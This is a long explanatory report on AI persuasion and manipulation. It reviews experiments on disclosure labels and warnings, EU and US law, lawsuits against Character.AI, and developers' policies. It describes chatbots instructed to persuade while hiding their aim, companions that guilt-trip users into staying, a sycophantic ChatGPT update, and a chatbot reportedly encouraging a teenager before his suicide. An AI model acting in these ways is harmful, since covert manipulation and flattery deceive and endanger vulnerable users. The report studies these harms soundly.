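Colorado and the UK give the typed message more protection than the brain recording because both treat information about a mental illness as sensitive wherever it comes from, and being tired or distracted isn't an illness. Delaware protects both. The headset maker probably couldn't sell the scores there, because a company may sell sensitive data only if the product or service strictly requires it.

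The results change if her employer gives her the headset. Article 18 becomes more relevant, because she may not be free to refuse, and her agreement means less. But Colorado's privacy law doesn't cover people in their role as employees, and according to Delaware News, Delaware's new law narrows a similar exclusion but doesn't end it.

They also change if she never mentions depression and the chatbot company instead infers from her late-night messages that she is lonely. Loneliness isn't a diagnosis, so even Delaware's rule on inferences may not apply, and the company could time its offer just as well. Of these laws and bills, only Vermont's original bill directly addressed that use, by forbidding suppliers to choose or tailor advertisements based on what a person had said. But it covered only chatbots that people would reasonably expect to help with their mental health, and it allowed a supplier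 to advertise the chatbot itself.

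## Does telling people they are being influenced protect them?

Telling people that they are talking to an AI makes almost no difference to how far it persuades them. Warning them that the AI may be trying to change their minds works better, and in recent experiments it reduced the AI's persuasive effect by up to about half. The laws in force mostly require only that people be told they are talking to an AI.

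### Four things a disclosure can reveal

A notice can disclose that the speaker is an AI, that someone paid for the message, that the system has instructions to persuade, or how the sender chose the recipient. The lender's chatbot could tell the customer that it is software, that the lender pays for it, that its job is to sell her a loan, or that it wrote this evening because her spending suggested she would be anxious. An honest notice about one of these can leave the others hidden. For example, "You are chatting with an AI" would be true in all four loan conversations, including the one with the false deadline.

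The usual argument for disclosure comes from the persuasion knowledge model, which the marketing scholars Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994. They argued that people gradually learn what persuaders want and how they work. A shop assistant's compliment means something different to a customer once she recognises it as a sales tactic, and she may discount it, argue back or leave. But recognising the tactic doesn't oblige her to resist it, and she may still buy the coat.

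An "AI" label identifies the speaker but not its purpose, so under the model there is little reason to expect it to protect people much. A "Sponsored" label comes closer to revealing the purpose, because payment implies one, yet more than half of the people who saw such labels in the book experiment still chose a sponsored title.

### Labels that say "AI"

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read a short argument by GPT-4o for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model wrote the argument, some were told that a human expert wrote it, and the rest saw no label. Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points on average. The AI label changed that increase by 0.1 points compared with no label, with a margin of error of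 just under two points either way.

The label gave many readers new information. Almost 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it, while only 31% of those who saw no label thought an AI had written the message. But the label also described the AI as an expert, which may have added some credibility.

Results differ between studies. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes experiments in which people judged arguments less persuasive, or liked vaccine messages less, when a label attributed them to AI. The results may differ because researchers measured different things, since people can give a message a low rating and still move towards its conclusion.

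Labels may matter more when readers would otherwise overestimate how many people are speaking. Someone who reads 50 comments against a new data centre may assume that 50 neighbours wrote them, and would probably think again if she knew that one program had written them all. Experiments with single messages don't test this, and people who run fake accounts are unlikely to label them.

### Disclosing the aim

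*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared an AI label with a fuller disclosure. In the study, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Its instructions were to persuade with facts and evidence and to conceal that goal. One group saw no notice. Another saw a card saying they were talking to an AI, and banners repeated this during the chat. The third group's card also gave the chatbot's goal, the position it would argue for and its instructions, including the order to conceal its goal.

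Attitudes moved by 12.6 points with no notice, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 with the full disclosure. Every group talked to the persuasive chatbot, so these figures compare attitudes before and after the conversation. The researchers could rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points from the AI label alone. Few people needed the label, since at least 98% of each group knew they had talked to a chatbot. Almost 30% of those who saw no label mistakenly remembered seeing one.

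The full disclosure seems to have worked much as Friestad and Wright would expect. People who saw it reported arguing back more in their heads and found the chatbot more manipulative, though they weren't detectably angrier. They also thought less of the campaign's methods and favoured stronger penalties for it. Using a chatbot at all might therefore harm an honest campaign.

Only four of roughly 500 people gave up while the full card was on their screen. But the researchers were paying them. A voter who received the same card in a text message might delete it, which would protect her completely.

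The experiment can't show which part of the disclosure worked. Participants may have reacted mainly to the order to conceal the goal. If so, a campaign that gave no such order would lose less influence by publishing its instructions. The researchers also chose policies on which AI had already proved persuasive.

About half of the effect remained, which doesn't necessarily mean that disclosure failed. A person who knows the chatbot's aim and still finds its evidence convincing has had a fair chance to resist, and the influence is no longer covert under Susser and colleagues' definition. But knowing the aim doesn't help her recognise a false statistic.

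### A one-paragraph warning

A warning may work even if it says nothing about the particular chatbot. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. They tested a one-paragraph warning that language models make unintentional mistakes, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side. Participants then talked to a model that usually argued against their existing view. They discussed housing with GPT-4.1 in the first experiment and one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5 in the second.

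The warnings reduced the change in attitudes by an estimated 48%, with a plausible range of 37% to 60%. In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the model would argue for, but this made no detectable difference.

The 48% is less certain than that range suggests. When the researchers combined the results in points instead of percentages, the warning reduced movement by 2.1 points. People who saw no warning moved by about 8.4 points, so the reduction looks closer to a quarter. However, the two averages weight the topics differently, and the 8.4 is very uncertain and probably includes some movement unrelated to the chatbot. The paper, released in September 2026, has not yet been peer reviewed. The warning seems to help, but another study is needed to measure how much.

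In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), AI was also less likely to persuade people after a longer lesson, in which they spent about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model in training. They learned more about AI too, but their AI literacy scores didn't predict how well they resisted persuasion. The lesson may have worked mostly by reminding them to be wary, which a one-paragraph warning can do in less time.

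Warnings don't always work, as the labels on sycophantic chatbots showed. People who see the same warning every day may also stop reading it, and we can't tell from a single conversation how quickly that happens.

### When the chatbot is right

A warning could also make people reject accurate information. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, trust in generative AI fell by only 0.8 points out of 100, a change indistinguishable from zero. That is encouraging, but they didn't test whether the warning weakened accurate or beneficial persuasion. For example, chatbots can talk people out of conspiracy theories, and a warning might make those conversations less effective.

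Suppose each conversation with a chatbot moves a person's belief by ten points, towards the truth in seven cases out of ten and away from it in the other three. On average, people end up four points closer to the truth. A warning that halves every effect leaves them only two points closer. If the effects are equally large in both directions, such a warning improves people's beliefs only where chatbots mislead more often than they inform.

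A notice shown only by chatbots instructed to persuade should therefore do less damage than a warning on all chatbots. But the notice depends on deployers admitting to those instructions, while a school or a supplier could give the general warning without deployers' help.

### Explaining the targeting

In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) showed people the text of real political advertisements from Facebook. They matched some of the advertisements to the participant's openness to new experience, a personality trait. A pop-up on half of the matched advertisements warned that the text seemed tailored to appeal to that person.

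Across three studies, 1,767 participants rated the matched advertisements about 0.15 to 0.22 points more persuasive on a five-point scale. The pop-up lowered the ratings by 0.03 to 0.06 points, too little to matter. The researchers suggest that some people may have taken the warning as confirmation that the advertisement suited them.

These were people's own ratings of persuasiveness, which are weaker evidence than a change of opinion. Participants also knew the personality data came from surveys they had answered. They might have objected more to data collected without their knowledge, or to a blunter notice such as "we chose this evening because you seemed anxious".

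*Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* (Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues, 2021) found that teaching people about their own personality helped them spot advertisements aimed at it. But the study measured detection, and people who recognize a targeted advertisement may still be persuaded by it.

### What the law requires

The table shows which of the four facts each law makes someone disclose to the target.

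| Law | Speaker is an AI | Who paid | Instructions to persuade | How the sender chose the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Yes, unless obvious | No | No | No |
| EU political advertising regulation | No | Yes | Partly, through a label saying the message is political advertising | Yes, if the sender used personal data |
| California's companion law | Yes, if users might think it human, and always for known minors | No | No | No |
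| New York's companion law | Yes | No | No | No |

Article 50 has applied to chatbots since 2 August 2026. Suppliers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* says this exception should be read narrowly. The Commission's press release, *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026), presents the rules as a way to reduce the risk of deception and manipulation. The rules may well reduce deception about whether the speaker is an AI, but the British experiment suggests they will do little to reduce persuasion.

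Deployers must also tell people when a system infers their emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. This rule wouldn't cover the timed loan offer, because spending records aren't biometric data.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, left the chatbot duty in place. It gave suppliers of older systems that generate text, images, audio or video until 2 December 2026 to mark their output so that software can detect it. It also weakened the AI literacy duty, so that suppliers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure it. Neither version of that duty required them to teach the public, so it wouldn't require them to show users a warning like Orchinik and Rand's.

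The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, requires much more. Each advertisement must carry a label and name its sponsor. If the sender used personal data to target it, the recipient must also be able to learn the main criteria and the logic behind them. The regulation doesn't govern AI chatbots, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr consider it a better model for chatbot rules than the AI label.

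However, Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU rather than comply with the law. Google announced its decision in November 2024 and Meta in July 2025, and both complained of legal uncertainty and practical difficulties. The law was meant to show Europeans who was paying to influence them, but as a result of it most political advertisements disappeared from the largest platforms. Parties can still publish ordinary posts, but the platforms' ranking determines who sees them. This probably suits parties that already have many followers better than newcomers, who have lost an easy way to buy attention.

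The American laws on AI companions focus on whether users know they are talking to software. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a reminder at the start of a conversation (at most once a day) and every three hours if the conversation continues. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires a notice if a reasonable person might otherwise think the companion was human. Companies must also remind users they know to be minors every three hours that they are talking to an AI and should take a break.

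Few conversations are likely to last three hours, and most users of a companion app presumably know that it is software. A reminder that the companion isn't human wouldn't tell them that its maker profits when they keep using it. Both laws also require safeguards for users who talk about suicide, which may well matter more than the reminders.

### Something to inspect

Disclosure can be useful even if the target ignores it, because other people can read it. OpenAI's labels on advertisements in ChatGPT let researchers count the advertisements and compare who received them. A newspaper can use a public archive to check whether a party has promised different things to different voters, which no voter could see from her own feed.

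Disclosures can also be false, but an investigator with the right access could check one in an afternoon by comparing a chatbot's published instructions with its real ones. Proving that the chatbot exploited a customer's weaknesses is difficult. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that disclosures of intent should be binding and open to audit.

The EU has given its AI Office some of the necessary powers. Under the 2026 amendment, the Office supervises most chatbots whose supplier also developed the underlying model. It can order a company to provide access to a system and explain it, and it can enter the company's premises, copy records and question staff. But it can use these powers only to enforce the AI Act, and Article 50 doesn't require anyone to state a chatbot's purpose. The Office may therefore have no public statement to compare with the company's files.

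Public advertising archives also need someone to enforce their rules and preserve their contents. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X 120 million euros, partly because its advertising archive and the data access it gave researchers did not comply with EU law. When Google stopped selling political advertising in Europe, years of past political advertisements disappeared from its public archive, according to the Irish researcher Liz Carolan.

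An archive for persuasive chatbots would have to work differently. Thousands of people may see the same advertisement, but every conversation is different, and many are too private to publish. The archive could instead contain the chatbot's instructions, its sponsor, the rule for choosing whom to contact and the results of any tests on users. Without the test results, it would omit tactics that nobody had written down, such as a guilt trip that the lender's chatbot had learned in training.

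## What do laws against manipulation forbid?

The EU bans manipulative AI only when it is likely to do someone significant harm. The ban can cover a chatbot that talks a user into a ruinous investment, but probably not one that persuades millions of people to buy a slightly worse book or wins over one voter in 200. Consumer law and the rules for large platforms cover some of what the ban leaves out. In the United States, juries have begun to hold companies liable for addictive design, but the companies are appealing, and free speech law limits what legislators can do.

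### The EU's two bans

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited two kinds of manipulation since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) bans certain techniques, whoever the target is, and Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting certain vulnerable groups. The *EU Commission Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in 2025, explain how the Commission interprets both bans, but they don't bind the courts.

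The first ban applies only if an AI system uses a subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive technique. A subliminal technique works below awareness, as when an image flashes past too quickly to notice. A manipulative one undermines a person's free choice, for example with background sounds that make her anxious, and a deceptive one gives her false or misleading information. The Commission says a system can meet this condition if it learned to manipulate from its training data or from people's ratings, even though "purposefully" seems to require intent. The lender in the loan example therefore couldn't escape the ban just by showing that nobody wrote the guilt trip. A supplier may escape it if the manipulation was "merely incidental" and the supplier had taken suitable precautions, though it isn't clear what counts as incidental.

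The technique must also have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour. This means appreciably impairing a person's ability to make an informed decision, so that she makes one she would not otherwise have made. An authority only has to show that this was likely. It normally considers an average member of the targeted group, but can consider a particular person if the system tailored the manipulation to her.

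Finally, the changed behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The Act doesn't define significant harm, but the guidelines mention serious damage to health, property or finances. They tell authorities to consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people suffer it and how vulnerable they are.

Article 5(1)(b) applies when a system exploits a vulnerability due to someone's age, disability or specific social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty. It has the same conditions on behaviour and harm as the first ban, but doesn't require proof that the person's ability to make informed decisions was impaired. Loneliness doesn't count as a specific social situation, because anyone may feel lonely, but the first ban may still cover a system that exploits it.

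Violating either ban can cost a company 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them. No authority appears to have fined anyone for manipulation under the Act by December 2026. The Commission gives the size of the fines as a reason for interpreting the bans narrowly, so the fines may limit what the bans cover. The Act exempts systems that serve only national security, so it wouldn't stop a European intelligence service from running fake personas.

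### A book, a teenager and an election

The table applies these conditions to three cases.

| Case | Technique or vulnerability | Distorted decision | Significant harm | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot secretly steers shoppers to a sponsored book | Probably a banned technique | Probably | No | Legal under the AI Act |
| A companion discourages a lonely teenager from leaving | Exploits her age | Probably, if she keeps staying | Only if it builds up over time | Depends on the evidence |
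| A model tilts millions of voters slightly towards a party | Perhaps a banned technique | For a few of them | Probably not | Probably legal under the AI Act |

In the book experiment, the chatbot that concealed its aim probably changed some decisions in a way the buyers couldn't see, but no buyer could have lost much on a book that cost a few dollars.

The timed loan offer is legal under the Act for a similar reason, because the customer got a good loan. Yet the guidelines describe a close variant as manipulation: an advertiser secretly infers people's emotions and offers them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy.

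The teenager's age brings her under Article 5(1)(b) whether or not she is lonely. One manipulative reply to her goodbye would do her little damage. In the companion experiment, even the most effective reply delayed adults only briefly. An authority would have to show that many such replies were likely to cause serious harm, such as depression or dependence on the app. The guidelines would help the authority because they count cumulative effects and give the example of a humanlike system that fosters unhealthy attachment in children and manipulates how long they stay. But they also allow ordinary attempts to keep users engaged, and they don't hold a supplier responsible for harm from outside causes it couldn't foresee. A company would presumably attribute the harm to the girl's family, her school or an earlier illness.

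The election is the hardest case to fit into the Act. If a chatbot used by 20 million voters moved one vote in 200 from one party to another, 100,000 votes would switch and the gap between the two parties would change by 200,000. Yet most users would vote as before, and nobody could identify those who switched. Voting for a different party also doesn't damage anyone's health or finances.

A regulator could argue that the electorate as a whole is the victim. Article 5(1)(a) covers harm to a "group of persons", and the guidelines name elections as a sensitive context. But the guidelines always require significant effects on individuals, and treat damage to society as something that may add to individual harm. A court might take a broader view.

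### When small losses add up

The threshold excludes some harms that are large in total. A chatbot that cheats 1,000 people out of 20,000 euros each causes 20 million euros of harm. So does one that leads ten million people to buy something worth two euros less to them than what they would otherwise have chosen, but the ban could apply only to the first.

There are good reasons to treat large and small losses differently. Losing 20,000 euros can ruin someone, and a ban that covered every slightly worse purchase would expose a lot of ordinary advertising to enormous fines. But AI is especially well suited to influence that causes small losses, because it can repeat a small push in millions of conversations at little cost.

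### What EU consumer law adds

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has been the EU's main law on unfair selling since 2005. Under it, a practice can be illegal if it is likely to lead an average consumer to make a different decision about a transaction, even if it causes no significant harm. Even accurate information can be misleading if a firm presents it in a way that distorts that decision.

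The directive also lists practices that are always illegal. One is falsely claiming that an offer will end very soon, so the lender's false deadline is illegal in the EU whether or not the customer loses money. Another is hiding that a company paid for its place in search results. The labelled chatbot in the book experiment is harder to classify because it disclosed the sponsorship.

Companion apps may also break this directive when they discourage people from leaving, because the Commission's guidance treats continuing to use a service as a decision about a transaction. Voting is not such a decision, so the directive doesn't cover the election case.

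On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed replacing the directive with a Digital Fairness Act. Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) describes a list of 52 practices that would always be unfair and an explicit ban on "dark patterns", interfaces that deceive or manipulate consumers. It is unclear whether a chatbot's persuasive paragraph would count as part of an interface. The proposal would also restrict personalisation that exploits people's vulnerabilities, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *Digital Fairness Act*. That could cover the timed loan offer if the final text treats an anxious evening as a vulnerability.

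The Commission estimates that the new law could save consumers up to 13.7 billion euros a year, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU to ban misleading online sales tactics and subscription traps* (2026). That is about 30 euros for each of the EU's roughly 450 million inhabitants. If the estimate is even approximately right, losses far below the AI Act's threshold can justify a major law.

Users would also be able to turn off addictive features such as endless scrolling. Several members of the European Parliament think these features should be off by default, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*. They have a point, because most people leave default settings alone, as most participants in the experiment on X had. The proposal still needs the agreement of the Parliament and the member states, and there is no timetable.

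### ChatGPT as a search engine

The EU's Digital Services Act fits the election case better. It requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to elections, children and users' wellbeing, and the European Commission can enforce it without finding an individual victim.

On 31 August 2026, the Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first chatbot subject to these duties. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. OpenAI must commission a yearly outside audit, keep a public archive of advertisements and give approved researchers access to data. It has until January 2027 to comply, and violations can cost it up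 to 6% of its worldwide revenue.

The DSA duties apply to ChatGPT's search function (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). A voter who asks ChatGPT to compare two parties may get an answer without a web search, and it is unclear whether the duties cover that answer. The Commission may claim broad authority, since it says it can examine the functions behind ChatGPT and related systems (Business Standard, *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*).

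Even where the duties clearly apply, OpenAI is the first to assess its own risks, and no rule specifies how far a chatbot may favour a political party. The duties would not apply to a chatbot with ten million European users. The most useful change may be researchers' access to data, because outsiders have had little evidence about how people use chatbots. The Commission does enforce the Act, and its fines totalled 870 million euros by the end of August, including 550 million against the shopping site AliExpress.

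### American consumer law

The main American consumer regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), can act against deceptive or unfair business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The FTC has long held that a small harm to many people can count as substantial injury. The ten million slightly worse purchases could therefore be illegal in the United States, although the EU's ban on manipulative AI wouldn't cover them.

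The FTC has used its powers against manipulative design. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the agency's claims that it had signed people up for Prime without their consent and made cancelling difficult. But these powers cover only commerce, so they don't protect a voter whose chatbot favours a party.

In the same month, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how their chatbots affect children and what they do to limit the harm. Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots* describes the inquiry as focused particularly on AI companions. The FTC doesn't appear to have published any findings. It has since opened a wider investigation into consumer and safety risks at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, according to Slashdot's *FTC Is Investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Companies Over Product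 Risks* (2026), which summarizes a CNBC report.

States can also sue. Mackie (2026) reports in *Inside the Race to Protect Children from AI* that Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI directly, on 1 June 2026. The state accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe while concealing its risks, and alleges that the chatbot causes behavioural addiction. No court has yet decided whether that is true.

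### Juries and addictive feeds

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman, known in court as Kaley, who had used YouTube from age six and Instagram from age nine. The jury awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. The sum is trivial for companies of that size, but thousands of similar suits are pending.

The case depended on separating the design of the feeds from the posts in them. Section 230, a 1996 law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the judge told jurors to ignore the content of the posts and videos Kaley saw, according to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*. Her lawyers argued instead that endless feeds, autoplay and notifications had hooked her.

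Jurors had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in the harm, but it didn't have to be the only cause. Meta pointed to Kaley's turbulent home life and said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. The verdict concerned one person, so it is weak evidence about how often feeds harm children.

The day before, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million over harm to children's mental health and safety. The judge in Los Angeles refused in June to overturn the verdict there, and Meta appealed in July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

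No second Los Angeles jury has tested the argument yet. A Florida teenager dropped his suit five days before his July trial. Meta settled the next case during jury selection in late October. Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that Snap, the last defendant, settled a few days later. Settlements compensate plaintiffs without establishing which designs are illegal.

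### Character.AI

The best-known case about a companion chatbot also ended in a settlement. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had become deeply attached to its chatbots and killed himself. According to court documents, a chatbot encouraged him to "come home" to it moments before his death. In January 2026, the company, its founders and Google agreed to settle her suit and four others on undisclosed terms (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*).

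The suits may still have changed the product. In late 2025, while they were pending, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The ban goes much further than reminding users that the companion isn't human, but it also takes the service away from teenagers whom the chatbots hadn't harmed.

Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October 2026. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, mentions both the lawsuits and the company's trouble making money, so the suits may not have been the main cause. A bankrupt company can rarely pay new victims in full, which is a weakness of relying on lawsuits after the harm has happened.

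### China's rules for humanlike AI

China's rules on humanlike AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft its internet regulator published in December 2025 was more specific about AI companions than any of the European laws. It barred suppliers from designing a service to make users addicted, control them psychologically or replace their contact with other people. It required suppliers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and not to obstruct anyone who wanted to leave. It also required a human employee to take over if a user talked about suicide.

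Under that draft, an AI companion that made a teenager feel guilty for saying goodbye would break the rules even if she came to no harm. An inspector could check this from transcripts, without working out what had caused a user's depression. But the draft also prohibited content that endangered national security or spread rumours that disrupted social order, and Chinese officials can use those categories against criticism of the government.

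### The free speech objection

Critics of laws against manipulation fear that a government with the power to ban persuasive speech will use it to silence its opponents. China bans manipulation and restricts political speech in the same set of rules. The American government already judges the ideology of the AI models it buys, but it would have far more power if officials could punish any company for a chatbot that manipulates voters.

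The First Amendment to the US Constitution prevents American governments from restricting most speech, but courts have not settled how it applies to feeds and chatbots. In 2024, the Supreme Court indicated that a platform expresses itself when it selects and ranks posts according to its own standards. It left open whether this also applies to an algorithm that responds only to users' behaviour. In 2025, a federal appeals court mostly declined to block California's restrictions on addictive feeds for minors, partly because it thought that whether a feed counts as expression depends on how it works.

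If courts keep to this distinction, an owner who deliberately favours one party may have more protection than an owner whose algorithm does so by accident. A law against political bias would then be least effective against the owners who most wanted to influence an election.

A further problem with chatbots is that no person chose the exact words. In Garcia's case, Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output. In May 2025 the judge said she was not prepared to treat the output as speech at that stage, a narrower ruling than the rejection Law Street Media describes. The case settled before she had to decide. Even if a model has no rights, its users have a right to receive information, and its developers may be expressing their own views through it.

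### Can the law avoid judging opinions?

Supporters of regulation reply that the law can restrict design, deception and harm to minors without judging anyone's opinions. The argument works well for some features of a feed. A rule that turns off autoplay at night, for example, applies equally to socialist and conservative videos.

A companion chatbot's design is harder to separate from speech, because much of it consists of words. To enforce a ban on making users feel guilty for leaving, a court would have to interpret what the chatbot said. The ban would still be neutral between political views, and legislators could make it easier to apply by requiring the chatbot to end the conversation once a user says goodbye.

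Rules against deception work well in commerce. The First Amendment doesn't protect false advertising, so a state can ban the lender's false deadline. Political lies are harder to ban. The Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that false statements don't automatically lose protection, and in August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes. An official who decides which claims about a candidate are false could easily favour one side.

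Legislators have more freedom to protect minors, but it has limits. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down a ban on selling violent video games to children, but in 2025 it upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to check visitors' ages, which means adults must prove their age too. Ambrose (2026) argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that age checks, content limits and blanket bans are ineffective, and prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Parental controls wouldn't help a teenager whose parents don't know she uses a companion chatbot, so a safeguard built into the app would protect more children.

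The reply fails for the model that slightly sways millions of voters. Deciding whether its answers lean towards a party requires deciding what balanced answers would be, which is a judgement about political viewpoints. Auditors could publish how the model describes each party and let readers judge, without giving officials power to order different answers. But an American court might still object if the state forced the company to take part in the audit.

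## How do AI developers limit persuasion by their own systems?

AI developers forbid some persuasive uses of their models and train the models to refuse certain requests. In one set of experiments, telling a model to use only accurate information cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds. But developers write these rules themselves and can change them, and outsiders have little information about how well developers follow them.

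### What customers may not do

OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* lets its models help a campaign's staff but not address voters on their behalf. A campaign may use the models to summarise polls, brainstorm slogans or draft a speech that a person will deliver. It may not use them to produce emails, texts or posts in bulk, to decide which voter should get which message, or to run a chatbot that talks to the public. Messages tailored to groups of voters break the rules even if a person reviews them first. OpenAI says it wants to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI. The chatbots that texted voters before the 2026 midterms would break these rules if they ran on OpenAI's models.

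Anthropic once had a similarly broad ban. In September 2025 it began allowing ordinary political writing but kept the ban on deception, disrupting elections and targeting voters. The change helps small campaigns that can't afford a copywriter, but someone has to decide which political messages are deceptive.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* also forbid customers to manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities. The lender's false deadline would break that rule, and the guilt trip probably would too, but OpenAI would have to notice them before it could act. OpenAI enforced its campaigning rules poorly at first. Before the 2024 US election, The Washington Post found that ChatGPT would readily break them, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies*. The Mozilla Foundation needed about five minutes to make personalised campaign advertisements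 with an ordinary subscription. Both tests involved much older models, so they don't show how well OpenAI enforces the rules now.

### Rules for the models

OpenAI's campaigning rule applies to "all users", which doesn't obviously include OpenAI. The documents that describe how a model should behave also contain promises by the company. In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promises not to let anyone use its models for large-scale manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. It also makes promises about its own products, including that people should be able to see the important rules behind ChatGPT's behaviour.

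OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" in which the model follows the Model Spec first, then instructions from OpenAI, the businesses that build on the model, and users. OpenAI doesn't want the model to pursue its own idea of what benefits humanity. This makes the model more predictable, but it also leaves OpenAI in charge of the rules that limit everyone else's instructions.

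Anthropic rewrote its constitution for Claude in January 2026, and the new version covers manipulation in more detail. Under it, Claude should influence people only through legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant. Its warning signs include influence that the person would be upset to discover. By that test, the timed loan offer looks manipulative even though everything in it is true. Claude should also encourage independent thinking, partly because a model that talks to so many people could have an outsized effect on what a society believes.

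Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should give the company's interests no special weight when advising people, and should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. These commitments are stronger than a usage policy, but Anthropic still trains the model, interprets the constitution and can amend it. A user who suspected a breach would have no practical way to prove it.

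*SpecEval* (2025) tested how well 16 models follow their developers' rules for model behavior. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% on an earlier version of Claude's constitution. GPT-4.1 scored 79% on OpenAI's rules but lower on avoiding political manipulation. In the main results, each company's model graded its own answers, so a high score shows that a model's answers fit its own interpretation of the rules, which may differ from a user's.

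### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI also has a plan for severe risks, the Preparedness Framework. In the first version, from 2023, OpenAI rated its models' persuasive ability on a scale from low to critical, as it did for cyberattacks and weapons. In April 2025 it dropped persuasion from the framework's risk categories. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would stop assessing this risk before releasing a model and would instead rely on its terms of service and on monitoring how people use the model.

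OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not fit its criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. The persuasion experiments partly support this, since they show modest effects that fade and no sign of sudden catastrophe. Monitoring can also reveal what no laboratory test would, such as the foreign influence operations that OpenAI has banned.

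But monitoring starts only after a model's release, and it is better at catching customers who abuse the model than at finding faults in the model itself. The flattering ChatGPT update came out less than two weeks after the new framework. The old persuasion tests might not have caught it either, because flattery is different from arguing a case. Like the EU's ban on manipulative AI, the definition of severe harm also leaves out influence that shifts millions of people slightly.

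Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI hadn't kept persuasion even as a research category, its label for risks it is still learning to measure. He had considered the inclusion of persuasion one of the original framework's best features, and pointed out that other companies' frameworks left it out.

### Google's threshold and the EU's code

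Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation five months later. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts and severe harm could reasonably result. The company calls the threshold exploratory.

If a model reached Google's risk threshold for persuasion, the company would develop safeguards and write a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body would then decide whether to release the model. It could consider whether another company already offered an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, because Google's release would then add little risk. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every company followed it, the least careful company's safeguards would become the standard for all of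 them.

The threshold in Google's framework concerns misuse by others. Google considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against misuse by its own staff, and the framework does not limit the company's own use of a persuasive model. Google aims to inform governments if a model crosses the threshold and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers less choice about which risks to consider. The AI Act requires the makers of the most capable models to assess "systemic risks", and they can voluntarily follow the code to show that they have done so. The code names four such risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. Akbulut and colleagues observe that the code, like the Act's ban, defines manipulation mainly by its harmful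 outcomes.

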